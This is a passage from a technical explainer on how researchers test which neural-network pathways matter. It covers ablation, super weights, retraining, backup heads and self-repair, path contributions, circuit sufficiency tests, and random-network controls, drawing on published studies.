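| Without the super weight, but with its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

A comparison with control sets would single out the super weight, since removing thousands of other large weights had almost no effect. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Someone who saw only this example might conclude that the weight stored a fact about winter.

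The weight sits in the MLP block of an early layer, where it amplifies an already large value into an enormous one. The residual stream carries this value, called a massive activation, through the rest of the model at the same position and with the same size, whatever the prompt. Sun and colleagues had described massive activations earlier and called them "indispensable bias terms", according to *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026). A bias term is a constant that a network adds regardless of its input.

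Training experiments support this description. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position and on every input. When researchers trained GPT-2 with a separate, learnable bias, massive activations did not appear. The network apparently needs a constant term, and learns one in its ordinary weights if the design doesn't provide it.

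A drop in accuracy after removing a massive activation is not evidence that the activation carries reasoning. Its value is the same for every prompt, so it cannot carry the difference between winter and summer, and something else must lead the model to "cold" rather than "hot". The later layers have learned to work with this constant present, and without it they shift probability towards common words and punctuation. The probability of "the" roughly doubled and that of a comma rose about tenfold. Comparing two ablations would reveal this without any knowledge of the mechanism, because setting the activation to zero removes the constant, while setting it to its mean changes very little.

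The constant explains only part of the damage. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, and report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The true figure may be lower, because on two of the seven tests the restored model's scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On the other five, the recovery is about 31%. The super weight also acts on other tokens, and this experiment does not show whether those effects are constant.

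Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so the apparent size of the damage depends heavily on the measure used. They also ran 1,000 texts through the smaller OLMo-1B. The same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes on every text, as one would expect if their function does not depend on the input.

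Subramanian and colleagues also say that the collapse does not occur in all language models, because removing very large weights from five other models had no measurable effect. This is weak evidence, since they chose those weights by size and may have missed the super weights. Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for spikes in activation, and stress that a super weight need not be the largest weight. The evidence that models differ is better for massive activations themselves, because Owen and colleagues (2025) found that suppressing them does not harm every model.

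### Retraining after the removal

Another way to deal with unfamiliar values is to train the network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, did this to evaluate methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and the test images, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should lead to a larger fall in accuracy.

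An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, showed the need for retraining by removing 90% of the pixels at random. A network trained on normal images scored 76.68% on those and 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on altered images scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information for most of the original accuracy, and the first network failed largely because the altered images were unlike any it had seen.

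But Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one for which they ranked the pixels. If accuracy falls even after retraining, they argue, the removed pixels were probably informative to the original network. This is reasonable if training works equally well both times, since a network that ignored those pixels could have done just as well without them. If accuracy does not fall, we can conclude much less, because the original network might have recognised a bird entirely by its colour, while the new one learned to recognise it by its shape.

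The same applies to pathways. If a researcher deletes the adding network's six units, retrains the other 54, and accuracy returns to 98%, the 54 units have learned to do the task, but the original network may still have depended on the six. If accuracy does not return, the cause may be a bottleneck rather than the loss of anything the pathway had learned, as with Biswas's pruned first layer. Because retraining shows what a network could learn without the pathway, a researcher who wants to find out what the original network used has to leave its other weights unchanged.

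Training with dropout, which switches off random parts during training, is a partial alternative. The network learns to treat zero as a sign that a part is missing, so zero ablation causes less spoofing. But Li and Janson note that dropout also encourages the network to spread the same work over many parts, which makes any single pathway harder to identify. It also doesn't help with a network that has already been trained without it.

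Retraining doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between rankings either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of the pixels from photographs of birds in two ways, without using any information about the network. Accuracy after retraining was 62% when the removed pixels were scattered and 5% when they formed a single rectangle. A ranking can therefore do well in ROAR just by grouping its top-ranked pixels together. Blurring a ranking cannot add information about the network, yet blurring the rankings of real methods improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Pathways concentrated in one layer could gain a similar advantage over scattered connections, so a test that retrains the network still needs control sets matched by layer.

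## Allowing for backup, compensation and cancellation

A badly chosen replacement value can make a pathway look more important than it is, but pruning can also understate a pathway's importance. A network may use a pathway and still lose no accuracy when a researcher prunes it. Another pathway may do the same work, later layers may compensate for the loss, or the pathway may have opposing effects that cancel out.

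### Two routes to one answer

Suppose a network decides whether a photograph shows a dog. Route A detects the ears, route B detects the tail, and every dog in the test set shows both. The network answers "yes" if either route is active. Half the photographs show dogs, so a network that always answers "no" scores 50%.

| Route A | Route B | Accuracy | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 100% | 50 |
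| Pruned | Intact | 100% | 50 |
| Intact | Pruned | 100% | 50 |
| Pruned | Pruned | 50% | 0 |

A researcher who pruned one route at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they account for everything the network can do.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives a fairer division of the credit. It is the average gain from adding a part, taken over every order in which one could add the parts. If v(S) is the number of points above guessing when only the routes in S are intact, then

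$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big] = \tfrac12(50) + \tfrac12(0) = 25$$

Route B also gets 25, and the two values add up to the full 50 points. But they do not show how the routes work together. Each value would also be 25 in a network that needs both routes, where pruning either one lowers accuracy by 50 points, and in a network where each route independently adds 25 points. The table of all four conditions distinguishes these cases, so it is worth reporting alongside the averages.

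Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. Suppose two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without the first rock, so that rock looks irrelevant. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that counterfactual tests systematically miss such causes in neural networks. Each layer contains many units that act at once, and some of them are likely to have similar effects. The problem therefore extends to any method that intervenes on one component at a time.

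Preemption is a related case, in which one cause acts and a backup would have acted in its absence. Route B might stay inactive unless route A fails. The four accuracies would be the same as before, but the intact network would use only route A. To find out which case applies, a researcher has to look at what each route does when nothing has been pruned.

### Backup heads

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in the two-names circuit were an early example of compensation in a language model.

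*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much backup heads mask the damage from ablating other heads. Ablating the three main copying heads changed the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Ablating those three together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

They also propose a way to find backups. For each remaining head u, they compare the effect of ablating it before and after removing the main set S:

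$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated},\ S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated},\ S \text{ intact})$$

Here 𝓔 is the size of the change in the model's output. A dormant backup has little effect while S is working and a large effect once S stops working, whereas an irrelevant head has little effect either way. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant part on any measure that tests parts one at a time in the intact model.

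Their score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for guessing. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the original three heads, not to general damage. However, the 94% is less impressive than it sounds because researchers first identified the backup heads with a similar test.

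### Direct and total effects

Compensation is easier to detect if one measures a component's direct and total effects separately. The direct effect on a logit is the amount the component's own output adds, with everything after it held at its normal value. The total effect, which ablation normally measures, also includes later components' responses.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of ablating layers in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated each layer's attention or MLP output by resampling. On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer could also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

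To find out why, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later layers}} \big(\mathrm{DE}_{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_{\text{intact}}\big)$$

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The reported 92% of variance explained at layer 23 measures how closely compensation tracked the size of the loss, not how much of the loss it restored.

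Some of the compensation came from later attention layers that increased their support for the answer, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Some also came from MLP blocks that normally reduce the model's confidence in its leading answer but reduced it less after the ablation. At layer 23, this weaker reduction accounted for almost all of the response. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout might cause compensation, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

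Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended these measurements to individual attention heads and to ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. Researchers have found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. In some cases, the right token's logit rose after the ablation.

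### How much is normalisation

Part of this self-repair involves no other component taking over. Just before computing its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. For a head that feeds only into this last step, Rushing and Nanda derive

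$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the right token's logit is 8, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the scale falls so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 8 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.35. The 2% change in scale offsets 30% of the head's direct effect.

By coincidence, Rushing and Nanda's own estimate is also about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They consider it rough, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair in total restored 60% of a head's direct effect and normalisation restored 30%, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

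This matters for pruning because zero ablation tends to shrink the residual stream most. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects. The scale fell on 91% of those tokens when they resampled the head's output, on 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and on all of them when they set it to zero. Holding the scale at its original value during the ablation removes this effect.

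### Opposition that exists before the ablation

The rest of the compensation doesn't have to come from backups either. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 1, the pair adds 0.3. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The first component's direct effect is 1 and its total effect is 0.3, even though no other component has taken over its function.

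Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They studied four language models judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict's strength. They changed these neurons' values in steps, from the normal value on a statement (a dose λ of +1) to the value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured E_r, the contribution of a later unit r to the verdict.

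If the later unit were a backup that switched on when the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. They found that it usually changed along a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The slope γ_r was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units tested. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning that the unit opposed the signal in the intact model and opposed it less as the signal weakened. In the two-names circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

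This is good evidence that much apparent repair is the release of existing opposition. But 13 of the units and three of the heads did not fit, so self-repair may have more than one explanation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out other smooth curves. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are hard to compare because Ahmad and colleagues adjusted one or two neurons on a single task, which probably changes the size of the residual stream much less than replacing a whole head's output.

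Components also often oppose each other when a model processes ordinary text. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to oppose each other, with an average similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, which shows that the opposition is a response to that layer. In those five families, pruning a layer therefore partly removes material that the next layer would have removed anyway. The pattern does not appear in GPT-2, so it cannot explain that model's backup heads.

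### Strong paths that cancel

A unit can also have little net effect because its own paths to the output oppose one another. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, introduce a way to measure this. They start from a baseline input, such as a black image, and change it gradually into the real input. At each moment, they multiply the sensitivities along a path, which are the rates at which each unit responds to the one before it. Adding up these products over the whole change gives the path's contribution:

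$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0}\,\frac{\partial A^0}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Each A is the activation of the path's unit in one layer, from the input (layer 0) to the output (layer L), and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

Their toy network computes d = a + b − ab. The inputs a and b each have a direct link to the output d, and both also feed a unit c, which computes ab and is subtracted from the output. When a and b are either 0 or 1, this is the dog network's "A or B". With a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, the four paths have these values:

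| Path | Contribution | Loss when only this path is removed | Output when only this path is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −½ | −1 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −½ | −1 | 0 |
| b → d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The second row's contribution is −½ because c's sensitivity to a equals b, which rises from 0 to 1 with α and so averages ½, and c is subtracted in the output. Only the contributions add up to the actual output of 1. The losses from single removals count the product ab twice, and keeping one path at a time leaves it out.

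Completely removing a leaves the output at 1, because this removes both a direct gain of 1 and a subtraction of 1. But cutting only the link from a to d reduces the output to 0, because c still subtracts 1. Pruning part of a pathway can therefore do more harm than pruning all of it. The contributions of a's two paths add up to ½, which is also a's Shapley value, although the two methods give different results in some networks.

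Liu and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation in a trained network that recognises handwritten digits. They selected a unit in the first hidden layer that was active on images of a 3 but contributed very little to the logit for "3". The unit has 16,384 paths to that logit through the next two layers. Many of these paths were strong, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancelled. The positive and negative totals were about as large as when the same unit strongly raised the logit for "9" or lowered the one for "8". An ablation that measures only the logit for "3" would make the unit look idle on these images.

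### What completeness guarantees

The contributions of all paths add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline. Liu and colleagues call this completeness. It also holds for groups of paths, so a unit's contribution is the sum of the contributions of the paths through it. Nothing is left out or counted twice, so we can compare the amount of cancellation at different levels of detail.

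The individual values can be wrong even when completeness holds, because adding 5 to one path's contribution and subtracting 5 from another's leaves the total unchanged. Completeness follows from the chain rule of calculus, so it holds equally for an untrained network. It also doesn't establish what information a path carries, or whether accuracy would fall without that path. Liu and colleagues provide evidence on the last point. They patched the 100 strongest paths of the digit unit and found that the effects followed the contributions closely.

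The values also depend on the baseline. In the toy network, suppose the baseline is a = 1, b = 0 instead of zero. Only b changes between this baseline and a = b = 1, so both of a's paths contribute nothing. b's direct path contributes 1 and its path through c contributes −1, which add up to the output's change of zero. Both sets of values are valid, because the first explains why the output is 1 and the second explains why turning on b makes no difference when a is already on.

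In the digit network, the pattern of cancellation was similar with black, grey, white and average images as baselines, though the unit's net contribution varied. On a few images, nearly all the paths changed sign. A researcher should therefore justify the choice of baseline and try several. The method also requires a lot of storage at the level of single neurons. For GPT-2 small, the sensitivities between one pair of layers would take up 2.5 terabytes.

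### Testing for hidden use

The most direct check for redundancy is to ablate pathways in combination. For two pathways, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

where each Δ is the loss from removing the parts named. In the dog network it is 50 − 0 − 0, or 50 points. *ConceptFlow*'s suggestion that its early pathways had redundant backups could be tested in this way. Twenty pathways have 190 pairs but more than a million possible combinations, so it is often more practical to remove the claimed pathways and then test every other part once, as Gong and colleagues do.

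Switching off random groups of parts can miss redundancy if the groups are small. In Bair and colleagues' search for mathematics heads, any particular pair would be switched off together in roughly one run in 2,750. Their 100 runs were enough to find heads that matter individually, but too few to find heads that back each other up.

However, a large interaction in accuracy does not prove redundancy. Suppose the right answer's logit leads by 3 and two unrelated pathways each add 2 to that lead. Removing either pathway leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays correct, but removing both makes the lead −1 and the answer wrong. Accuracy changes as it does in the dog network, even though the effects on the lead are additive. Researchers should therefore calculate the interaction from the logit difference as well. Removing more parts also produces more unusual activations, so a fair comparison removes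 the first pathway with a matched control set instead of the suspected backup.

Direct effects can reveal a pathway that contributes to the answer even when removing it barely changes the output. They cannot replace total effects, because many early components affect the output only through later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. If the two measures disagree, a researcher can ablate the pathway while holding suspected compensating parts at their original outputs. When Gong and colleagues did this, holding fixed the heads their score had identified, the correct name's lead fell sharply. This confirms that those heads had been supporting the answer after the ablation.

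If pruning a pathway leaves accuracy unchanged, that is evidence that accuracy does not depend on that pathway alone, but the network may still use it. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models. They found that the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy could change considerably even when accuracy did not, so some of the removed layers had effects that did not show up in accuracy.

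Accuracy can also stay flat because it is already too low to fall further, as with some of Li and Subramani's models on logical expressions. On one test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Llama-2 7B scored 49.4% intact and 49.1% without eight of its attention layers, so the test could not have shown whether those layers mattered.

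## Running the model on the pathways alone, and on rival pathways

A sufficiency test keeps the pathway intact and ablates everything else. This is much more drastic than pruning the pathway, since it may remove over 90% of the network. If the model stays accurate, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the intact network reaches its answer through the pathway. Researchers usually find such pathways by searching for parts that pass this same test, and a search can find parts that pass for reasons that have little to do with how the intact network works.

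### Sufficiency, completeness and minimality

Let f be the intact network, and let f_K be the same network with only the parts in K intact. If D measures how far apart two outputs are, a pathway set P is sufficient, to within a tolerance ε, when

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(f(x),\, f_P(x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The whole network always passes this test, so sufficiency is only informative if P is also small. A set is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous, which means that removing any part e from it changes the output noticeably:

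$$\delta(e) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(f_P(x),\, f_{P\setminus e}(x)\big) > \varepsilon$$

A set is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the task, including backups. To test this, a researcher removes the same parts K from the pathway set and from the full network N, and checks that performance F suffers equally:

$$\max_{K\subseteq P}\; \big|F(f_{P\setminus K}) - F(f_{N\setminus K})\big| \le \varepsilon$$

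The dog network, in which the ears and the tail each suffice for the right answer, shows how these standards can conflict.

| Pathway set | Accuracy alone | Set without route A | Full network without route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Routes A and B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Route A is sufficient and minimal but incomplete, because removing it ruins the set's performance without affecting the full network's. The two routes together are sufficient and complete but not minimal, because removing either one alone causes no loss. Wang and colleagues, who applied all three standards to the two-names circuit, avoided this conflict by testing a part's necessity after removing other parts. Once route B is gone, removing route A lowers accuracy by 50 points, so route A counts as necessary. This method requires a much larger search. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million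 subsets, so researchers can only sample them.

The result also depends on whether the test keeps whole nodes or only specific edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that measured accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of a circuit's nodes instead of only the edges in the circuit. Most of a circuit's measured accuracy can therefore come from connections outside the circuit.

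### Matching the model's mistakes

Jacovi and Goldberg's advice against using correct labels to judge faithfulness also applies to the search for circuits. A circuit should reproduce the model's own output, including its errors, but many searches reward circuits for giving the correct answer. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this can go badly wrong.

Zhang studied DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, and looked for small sets of its 74,160 nodes that could decide whether an image belongs to one particular class, such as American alligators. The search gives each node i an adjustable number m_i and keeps the node if this number is positive. It then minimises

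$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{CE}\big(z^m(x),\, y(x)\big) + \lambda\sum_i \sigma(m_i)$$

The first term penalises the reduced network, whose scores are z^m(x), for decisions that differ from the target y(x). The second term penalises large circuits. The search changes only which nodes are ablated and leaves the weights fixed.

As a check, Zhang had the search look for a circuit that follows an absurd rule, assigning images of an unrelated class to the target class. The intact model does not follow this rule, but the resulting circuits, which used 19.0% of the nodes, followed it with 92.9% accuracy on images not used in the search. When the labels were random, leaving no rule to find, accuracy stayed near chance at 52.5%. In a version of the model with 90% of its weights removed, circuits trained on the correct labels separated their classes better than the model did (90.4% against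 82.6%).

Zhang therefore uses the model's own decisions as the target. The search is then no longer rewarded for correcting the model's errors, but the circuit it finds may still not produce those decisions the way the model does. A search that can create a rule for labeling pizzas as alligators could presumably also create a new way to produce the model's usual answers.

The measure of agreement needs some care too. If a model assigns 5% of images to a class, a circuit that never does so agrees with it 95% of the time. Zhang uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

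$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example both are 0.95, so kappa is 0. To compare circuits from different models fairly, Zhang trimmed them to the same kappa for each class, 0.69 on average. At that level, a circuit in the unpruned model contained 15.0% of the nodes, so it was not very small, and it did not match the model very closely.

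Normalisation can also inflate a small circuit's accuracy. It amplifies what remains after an ablation, as in Rushing and Nanda's study, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Zhang held the normalisation scale at its value in the intact model, circuits trained on labels lost 22.6 points of accuracy. Zhang's main method prevents this amplification by dividing by the larger of the intact model's scale and the circuit's own.

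A further experiment is more convincing because the search did not optimise for it. Zhang pruned 70% of the model's weights in one step, then restored some of those inside a class's circuit, about 4% of the weights in the model's main layers. This reversed 93% of the damage, measured as the total fall in the log-probability of the right class over 100 classes. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes reversed at most 42%. The circuits therefore identify weights that matter to their classes, though they may not reproduce the model's method.

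### Six published circuits under test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three statistical tests.

Their equivalence test asks whether the circuit outscores the full model about as often as the full model outscores it. If s is the score on a random input, a circuit passes unless the data contradict

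$$\left|\,P\big(s(f_P(x)) > s(f(x))\big) - \tfrac12\,\right| < 0.1$$

The independence test removes the circuit and compares the remaining network's scores with the intact model's. If the two sets of scores still vary together, the remaining network contains some information about the task.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues first estimated how much a useless edge affects the score. They added a random path to the circuit, cut one of the new edges and recorded the change in the score, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times. Cutting an edge that belongs in the circuit should change the score more than 90% of these random cuts did.

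They applied the tests to six circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming a function's next argument) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a date with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

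The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from toy transformers. The two failing circuits were far from minimal, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the two-names circuit with little effect on how well they matched the model. Both circuits still matched the model better than random circuits 90% of the model's size, so they are not arbitrary.

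The equivalence test is an odd measure of similarity because it counts how often the circuit's logit difference is higher than the model's and ignores by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 higher on every sentence fails, while one that is far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a failure, and passing is easier with less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure. The results for the compiled networks show that correct circuits can pass, but they do not show that wrong ones would fail.

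One of their findings bears directly on pruning. On the greater-than and two-names tasks, replacing the circuit's activations with those from altered prompts moved the output further from the original than replacing the whole model's activations did. This did not happen with zero ablation, which sets the activations to zero. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

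### A network trained to have small circuits

The best evidence that pathways can be both sufficient and understandable comes from networks designed to have such pathways. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

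They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a search like Zhang's looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The search deleted nodes by replacing their activations with their averages. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuits severely harmed performance.

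The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that second signal determines which mark comes next. This account is specific enough to check, and Gao and colleagues used patching to test their descriptions of the nodes.

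An even better test came from a circuit that determines whether a list of numbers should end in one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, treating a higher average as deeper nesting. It should therefore be easy to make the circuit fail. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and the unpruned model did so. They also got it to add an extra closing bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment.

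These predictions are stronger evidence than a high sufficiency score, because they concern the intact model and inputs that the search never used. The explanation is still incomplete, because the description of the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Gao and colleagues also chose the three circuits they examined by hand because those circuits seemed simple.

It is less clear whether the results apply to ordinary dense models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They tried to connect the two kinds by training a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the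 dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the dense model has a corresponding signal that can affect its output, but not that it computes the signal with the same few connections. The training also rewarded agreement between the two models, so some agreement is expected. Long lists caused errors in dense models of similar ability as well as in the sparse model, which is better evidence of a shared mechanism.

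Making a dense network sparse after training does not seem to have the same benefit. Among circuits that matched their models equally well, Zhang found that those in pruned image models were slightly larger than those in the original, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all nodes. Zhang hypothesises that training can organise a computation around sparse weights, whereas later pruning removes weights from a computation already organised differently. If so, the tidy circuits may be a product of sparse training rather than a simplified picture of what dense models do.

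### When the search makes the pathway

Gao and colleagues' search rewards correct answers, so it could have the problem that Zhang found. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, examined this by training sparse models on simple stories. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense one, held on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

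Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran home," the circuit had to produce "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. About 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy above 95%. The ordinary task of producing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is a smaller difference than one would hope.

This is possible because there are so many sets of nodes to choose from. In a hypothetical network with 10,000 nodes, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 of them, so the choice can encode about 290 bits of information. Drori used ten names, and a rule that assigns each name to one of two words takes only ten bits. Most sets of nodes do nothing useful, but the search can find nodes whose unwanted effects happen to cancel out.

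Circuits for sensible tasks can also work differently from the model. In the intact model, one attention head finds the name in the sentence and passes on its gender. In the circuit, this head attends equally to every word. It can still pass on the gender because the search kept only those of its inputs that respond to names and barely respond to other words. Someone who studied only the circuit would see no sign that the model's method includes finding the name.

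The most serious discrepancy appeared in a simplified version of the two-names task, with sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The pronoun always refers to the first person. In the sentences used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only matching the first name works when both names have the same gender. The intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and data orders. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were sufficient on the original sentences but gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched,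 so they misrepresented how the model does the task.

Drori's results don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits have the same faults. Drori replaced deleted nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits, but suspects that using average values would have given more faithful circuits. Holding the normalisation scale fixed helped the circuits generalise in a larger model but made them generalise worse in a smaller one.

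A reader's comment on Drori's post suggests a better test. Instead of always ablating everything outside the circuit, one can ablate different random subsets of it. For a random set R of outside parts that stay intact, the requirement becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,R}\; D\big(f(x),\, f_{P\cup R}(x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The ordinary sufficiency test covers only the case in which R is empty. A circuit that depends on a lucky combination of ablations will tend to fail when some of the missing parts are restored, while one that the intact model uses is more likely to pass. The comment also suggests deliberately choosing the most damaging subsets, with limits to avoid exploiting random noise.

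### Untrained networks as a control

Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) searched image networks with random, untrained weights and still found accurate subnetworks. Because these networks had learned nothing, the search must have created the ability by choosing which weights to keep.

Another reader of Drori's post objected that one can find a usable screw among enough randomly shaped pieces of metal, and that this doesn't make it pointless to study real screws. The objection is fair, because accurate subnetworks in random networks don't show that those in trained networks are artefacts. But their existence means researchers can't distinguish the two by accuracy alone, so they also need to know how good a circuit the same search would find in an untrained network.

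*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such comparisons in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

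The paper collects similar results from interpretability, in which researchers obtained plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks from probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and methods that rank parts of the input. Its own example uses BERT, an early language model, with random weights. Some activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. It is harder to catch results that are well above chance but no better than the same method achieves on a random network.

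The proposed remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative, chosen according to what the test needs to show. Randomising every weight shows what the architecture and the method can produce without learned weights. Randomising one block at a time shows whether a result depends on what that block learned. Testing a partly trained copy of the network shows whether the result appeared along with the ability it is supposed to explain.

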